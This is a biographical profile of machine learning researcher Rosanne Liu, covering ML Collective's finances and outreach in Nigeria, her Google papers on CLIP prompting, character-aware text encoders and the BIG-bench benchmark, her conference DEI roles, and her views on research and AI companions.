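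Liu's answer to the culture of announcing successes is the failure CV, a public list of rejections. She told Super Data Science that beginners get a false picture of research when they never hear about failed experiments, rejected papers, or collaborators who did nothing and still claimed credit. She tries to keep such a list, but said the idea had not spread as she had hoped. The organisers of the 2024 ICLR social did something similar. After 20 minutes of success stories about collaboration, they gave 20 minutes to "horror stories", with four minutes for each speaker.

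Liu said in 2020 that if she had to judge ML Collective by one number, she would choose the number of new collaborations. Her personal goal was to appear in the acknowledgements of other people's papers.

### Money, time and results

Liu had doubts about the plan from the start. She spent half a day on a logo and a whole night arranging virtual rooms for an event, and began to wonder whether she was still a researcher. She expected open collaboration to be slower, because strangers need time to get used to each other. Nobody was paid. When her interviewers asked how she would make the organisation sustainable, she told them to ask her in three years.

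Three years later it was still running, on very little money. Cause IQ's *ML Collective*, a profile that draws on tax records, shows that the group filed Form 990-N for 2021 and 2022. This short notice is for charities that normally take in $50,000 a year or less, and it doesn't include a breakdown of income or spending. The profile also lists two grants, of $18,500 and $12,634. Cause IQ wrongly classes the group as a medical research organisation, so its other details may need checking.

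By June 2022 Liu had a job at Google. She recommends that members also earn their living elsewhere, and this arrangement has kept ML Collective running. But she had also hoped to show that non-profit research could be another career option, which ML Collective cannot offer because it pays no salaries.

Evidence about research results comes almost entirely from ML Collective itself. In slides from October 2021, its language group reported submitting two papers to ICLR. The group also called the shortage of mentors "a huge limiting step" and asked whether it was the biggest bottleneck for members' careers. In November 2023, members still found mentoring useful but hard to arrange. At the July 2022 town hall, members proposed a regular survey to count papers, university admissions and new connections. Liu had named new collaborations as her measure of success more than a year and a half earlier,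 but apparently nobody was counting them systematically. The November 2023 notes do not mention a survey.

The clearest results are in Africa. ML Collective's *Help MLC Support Deep Learning Indaba Attendees* (2022) raised $17,610 to send eight young Nigerian researchers to the continent's main machine learning meeting, in Tunis. The next year, 51 Nigerian students travelled more than 40 hours by bus to the meeting in Accra, where some of them founded a local chapter, MLC-Nigeria. ML Collective's *Support 25 MLC-Nigeria members to attend Deep Learning Indaba* (2024) then raised $18,070 for 25 people. Four of the original eight were among them, so at least half were still involved two years later.

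In its appeal *Support 25 MLC-Nigeria members to attend Deep Learning Indaba 2025* (2025), ML Collective claims that it has helped dozens of Africans attend the Indaba since 2021 and that many went on to publish. The numbers for 2022 and 2024 support "dozens", although the Indaba did not take place in 2021. The appeal gives no count of publications, and without a comparison group nobody can tell how many of these researchers would have published anyway.

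### Activity in 2025 and 2026

MLC-Nigeria had about 150 active members across sub-Saharan Africa, according to the 2025 appeal. The group hoped to send 25 researchers to Kigali, most of whom had never presented their research before. They were working on subjects such as sickle cell screening and speech technology for African languages. The appeal raised $13,140 of its $20,000 target, enough to send about 16 people at the stated cost of $800 each.

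The regular meetings continued as well. ML Collective's Bluesky posts announced DLCT talks from May to August 2025, including a five-part series on how language models work internally. One speaker, Joshua Batson, presented Anthropic's *Biology of a Large Language Model*, so the reading group also covers papers that already get attention. By the middle of that year, ML Collective's video channel included Research Jam 27. The ninth had taken place by July 2022, so there has been roughly one every two months since then.

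There is less evidence for 2026. In January the home page still listed research jams, office hours, the reading group and free computing time, and included a call for volunteers to run them.

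## What has she done at Google and for the research conferences?

Liu joined Google Brain, the company's deep learning research group, between early 2021 and June 2022. Her guest biography at Weights & Biases in early 2021 listed ML Collective as her only current post, and The Gradient introduced her as a research scientist at Google Brain in June 2022. Google merged Brain with DeepMind, its London-based AI laboratory, in April 2023. By 2024 she was a manager at the combined laboratory and still did research, according to ICLR. It is unclear whether she held the same post in 2026.

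A Girl Geek speaker biography from her time at Brain lists her interests as training dynamics, model capacity and scaling, which continue her work at Uber. Her best-known papers from Google instead examine what trained models can do and where they fail.

### Telling a classifier what a platypus looks like

An ordinary image classifier learns a fixed list of categories from labelled examples. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, can sort pictures into categories that the user defines. It turns each picture and caption into a list of numbers of the same length, and its training brings the lists for matching pictures and captions close together. The user writes captions for each category, and CLIP assigns the picture to the category whose captions are closest to it. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model gets no labelled examples of the task.

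The usual captions were very plain. For ImageNet's 1,000 categories of photographs, CLIP's developers wrote 80 templates, such as "a photo of a" followed by the category's name. Each template had to suit every category, so none could mention details such as a platypus's bill or webbed feet. In *What does a platypus look like?* (2022), Pratt, Covert and colleagues had a language model write the captions instead. Sarah Pratt, the lead author, was a student researcher at Google, and Liu was the third of four authors.

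The team asked GPT-3 a few questions about each ImageNet category, including the one in the paper's title, and collected 50 one-sentence answers per category. GPT-3's description of a tree frog, for example, includes its large eyes, which help distinguish it from other frogs. CLIP converted each answer into numbers, and the program averaged these to represent the category. Neither model needed further training.

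| Dataset | Accuracy with hand-written templates | Accuracy with GPT-3 descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.54% | 76.69% |
| Textures | 55.20% | 61.70% |
| Scenes | 69.31% | 73.31% |
| Aircraft models | 32.88% | 36.11% |
| Car models | 77.53% | 77.63% |
| Average of all 15 datasets | 73.43% | 74.80% |

Accuracy improved on all 15 datasets, though often only slightly. On ImageNet, the method classified one more picture correctly in every 87. It also saved work, since the researchers wrote 45 different questions for the 15 datasets, compared with 175 templates in the standard approach. When they used the same three questions everywhere, accuracy still improved on 13 datasets, but it fell by 2.1 percentage points on satellite images and by 1.0 on cars. Someone also has to tell GPT-3 what kind of thing a category is, or it may describe a boxer as an athlete when the dataset contains dogs.

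Pratt and colleagues found that 25 descriptions per category were enough to beat the 80 templates on ImageNet. Even a single question was enough, but they had picked the question that gave the largest gain, so a user who chose one without testing might do worse.

Liu told Super Data Science that the paper was very hard to publish because reviewers objected that the team was "just prompting". The method is simple, as she said, but prompting soon became a normal part of research. She regards the paper as one of the first to link different models to perform a task.

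Another of her papers, *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also improves a trained network without retraining it. The paper, which her Google Research profile summarises, is about recognising inputs unlike anything in the training data. For each input, the method deletes about 90% of the numbers a late layer produces and simplifies or lightly adjusts the rest. On ImageNet, this made unfamiliar images easier to detect, with no noticeable loss of accuracy on familiar ones.

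### Why image generators misspelled words

In 2022, an image generator could produce a convincing postage stamp but misspell the words on it. Liu, Garrette and colleagues (2022) traced much of the problem to the text encoder, which converts the user's prompt into numbers that the rest of the system uses to make the image, in *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering*.

Most text encoders first cut the prompt into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words, and replace each token with an identification number. If "stomach" is token 9,214, the encoder looks up what it has learned about that token, but nothing in the number indicates that the word has seven letters or starts with an s. The researchers call such an encoder character-blind. A character-aware encoder receives the letters separately, which takes more computation because the prompt becomes a longer sequence.

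To measure the difference, the team built a test called WikiSpell. The model receives a word from the online dictionary Wiktionary and has to write it out with a space between the letters. The researchers compared T5, a character-blind model, with ByT5, a character-aware variant. They kept each encoder fixed and trained only the part that writes the answer, so a correct answer depended on spelling information the encoder had already retained. They also tested PaLM, a much larger character-blind model, with 20 examples in its prompt.

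| English words, by frequency | T5, 11 billion parameters | ByT5, 300 million parameters | PaLM, 540 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common 1% | 66% | 97% | 100% |
| 1–10% | 69% | 97% | 99% |
| 10–20% | 73% | 96% | 99% |
| 20–30% | 68% | 96% | 99% |
| Rarest 50% | 65% | 97% | 99% |

T5 was no better at spelling common words than rare ones. The smallest T5 spelled 14% of the most common words correctly, compared with 29% of the rarest. This is because 87% of the most common words are single tokens for T5, while its tokenizer splits rarer words into several pieces, which reveal something about their spelling.

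PaLM's near-perfect English spelling was a surprise, since its input doesn't show the letters inside each token either. Liu and colleagues call this the "spelling miracle". They suggest that PaLM may have learned spelling from pronunciation guides, typing errors and alphabetical lists on the web, but they did not test this. PaLM spelled less well in other languages, with 63% accuracy in Thai. It was also too large to be practical as the text encoder of an image generator.

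The team then trained image generators with different encoders, had each one draw signs for 500 different words, with four images per word, and used text-recognition software to read the signs. The best accuracy rose from 75% to 94% on common words and from 47% to 83% on rare ones. Among generators trained on the same data for the same number of steps, those with character-aware encoders scored at least 25 points higher on common words and 30 points higher on rare ones. The true gap may be wider, because the software sometimes marked correct signs as wrong, and in a hand check it did so more often for the character-aware generator.

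The mistakes also fit the explanation. A character-blind generator asked for "fought" might write "fighted". On 23 irregular verbs, these generators wrongly added "-ed" in 11% of images, while the character-aware ones never did. The character-blind encoder evidently kept the word's meaning and tense but not its letters.

On general prompts, however, human raters thought the T5 generator followed the request better than the purely character-aware ones in about 60% of cases. The researchers solved this by adding a small ByT5 encoder to T5, which made the encoder only 4.8% larger. The combined version spelled much better than T5 alone and followed general prompts about as well. It still sometimes dropped, repeated or merged letters, which the team attributed to the part of the system that draws the image.

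Besides their access to letters, T5 and ByT5 differ in their training data. ByT5 was trained on over 100 languages and saw about 70 times less English than T5. That should have put it at a disadvantage on English words, so its better spelling is still good evidence for the team's explanation. Liu told Super Data Science that by 2024 image generators could all spell fairly well. She hoped that companies were using her team's technique but could not tell, because they disclose so little about their models.

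### A benchmark with 442 authors

Liu's largest project at Google was the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark, or BIG-bench, which a team there started before she arrived. The team wanted a better way to evaluate language models and asked other researchers for test questions. The benchmark's name refers to Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human. Liu was one of the core organisers, but she told Super Data Science that "it's hard to say it's my paper" when it has more than 400 other authors.

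Anyone could propose a task by submitting its files to a public code repository. The core team at Google checked the submissions, put them into a standard format, ran models on them and analysed the results. By 2022 the benchmark had 207 tasks from 442 authors at 132 institutions. The tasks cover subjects from linguistics and childhood development to physics, social bias and software, according to her Google Research profile. Human experts also did all the tasks, for comparison.

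The organisers tested models from OpenAI and Google, ranging from millions to hundreds of billions of parameters. Larger models gave better answers and better estimates of how likely they were to be right, but all of them did poorly compared with people. Scores rose gradually with size on tasks that mainly required knowledge. On tasks with several steps of reasoning, scores often stayed low and then jumped at a certain size. Social bias usually increased with size when the context was ambiguous, though a suitable prompt could reduce it.

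The best models soon beat the average human rater on 65% of BIG-bench's tasks, according to *A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023). Other researchers therefore selected 23 tasks on which models still lagged behind and called them BIG-Bench Hard. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) explains that they also left out tasks with fewer than 103 examples, more than three subtasks, no human scores, or answers that were awkward to mark.

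Models then became able to solve much of that version too, and in 2025 researchers introduced BIG-Bench Extra Hard. Google DeepMind's information page *Gemma 4 31B* lists a score of 74.4% on this test for that model, which is small enough to run on a workstation. An earlier Gemma model of similar size scored 19.3%, but without the step-by-step reasoning that the newer one used.

Junlin Liu, An and colleagues (2026) argue in *General365* that difficulty was only part of the problem. They say many questions in the two harder versions come from the same templates, so a model can learn the pattern. They paired each question with its nearest neighbour and had a language model rate how similar the reasoning was, from 0 to 5. The average was 4.71 for BIG-Bench Hard and 4.80 for Extra Hard, compared with 2.16 for their own benchmark of everyday reasoning puzzles. The best model they tested in April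 2026 scored 62.8% on those puzzles, but they had removed questions that leading models solved easily, so low scores were partly a result of the design.

No single benchmark has taken BIG-bench's place. Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4 31B* lists nine tests in the company's current index of model ability, none of which is BIG-bench or one of its harder versions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that models now take only months to master tests designed to last for years.

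Liu had made much the same point in 2024, when she told Super Data Science that an evaluation is almost out of date as soon as it is released. If the questions are public, they can end up in a model's training data, and a high score may then reflect memorization. Keeping the questions secret prevents this, but outsiders then have to trust the evaluator, and she thinks most evaluators are not completely neutral. Some have investors with a stake in the result, or founders who are friends with the people whose models they test.

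She also discussed how Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions, compromises by hiding the test answers but telling competitors their scores. People can still adjust a model until its score rises, so the organiser has to limit the number of attempts. Beyond that, her advice was to keep inventing new tests.

*General365* illustrates both of her concerns. Its questions are public, so future models may train on them, and most of the researchers behind it work for Meituan, a Chinese company whose LongCat models are in the ranking. But Meituan's best model came 16th out of 26, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism.

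### Travel money, visa letters and complaints

Liu was diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) chair of ICLR from 2022 to 2024 and of NeurIPS in 2023. She shared at least two of those posts with a co-chair. She had started by reviewing papers as a student, and later organised workshops and served as an area chair, supervising other reviewers. She thinks she got the DEI posts because of her work at ML Collective and a popular talk about how underrepresented researchers suffer in the field.

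She told Super Data Science that the job had two fixed parts: dividing up money for people who could not afford to travel to the conference, and writing letters to support visa applications. The letters confirmed that someone was due to speak but had no power over border officials. The chairs also handled complaints. If someone asked why all the invited speakers were of the same race, the chairs had to raise it with whoever had invited them.

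Erin Grant, her co-chair at NeurIPS, defined DEI as "anything that's not set in place right now". This broad definition let the chairs take on problems nobody else was dealing with, but it also makes their success hard to judge. Liu gave no figures for how many people received money or were able to attend as a result.

She acknowledged that DEI had "kind of a bad rap" in the Bay Area but did not explain what its critics object to. A common objection to such programmes is that they favour people for their race or gender instead of judging their work. Liu said her own concern was wider than race or gender. She thinks that people with the same training and life story dominate the popular areas of machine learning, and that many of them say they started playing computer games at about three. She tells newcomers that she did not have a computer until she was 21, so that such stories do not put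 them off.

Her answer works well for the travel money, which depends on financial need and does not affect which papers the reviewers accept. It is less complete for the choice of speakers, where the complaint she described was explicitly about race.

### Curiosity, understanding and AI companions

Liu separates research that pursues a shared goal, such as first place on a benchmark, from research that starts with one person's curiosity. She told Super Data Science that researchers should ask whether someone else would do the work if they did not. For a shared goal the answer is usually yes, because the target is clear and many people are competing to reach it. An odd question that only one person has noticed may go unanswered unless that person pursues it. She still considers goal-driven research important because it moves the field forward.

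Some of her own papers fit her description of curiosity better than others. The spelling study fits it well, since it began with a strange failure and looked for the cause. The platypus paper was, as she said, partly an attempt to beat a benchmark, and BIG-bench gave other researchers new scores to compete over. Her test also leaves out timing. An important result may be worth having a year earlier even if someone else would eventually have found it.

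She admitted that it was becoming harder to follow one's curiosity, because anyone who finds an interesting weakness in a language model now suspects that a larger model will not have it. She thinks the effort to understand models does not have this problem, because there is always more to understand. She expects that work to get harder as models become more capable, just as people are harder to understand than her dog, whose three motives are company, food and play.

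Her spelling study supports the first part of this argument. Making the model much larger almost eliminated its spelling mistakes in English, but did not show how it had learned to spell. The comparison with a dog is weaker evidence that larger models must be harder to understand, and she offered no measurements.

In her long interviews of 2021 and 2024, Liu took no position on catastrophic risks from AI or on regulation. In May 2024 she published an essay, *I Hope You Still Try*, about a more personal danger, a future in which people prefer AI assistants to one another. When the host of Super Data Science suggested that people might enjoy talking to an attentive chatbot more than to a human, she replied that everyone definitely would if it were well tuned. She said that other people can embarrass or intimidate us, while a chatbot is trained to be pleasant and nobody has to worry about offending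 it.

She called this outlook pessimistic and the outcome bad. Her reasons don't fully support her prediction that everyone would prefer the machine. They explain why a conversation with a chatbot is easier, but people also value friends for things that are not easy, such as being needed in return.
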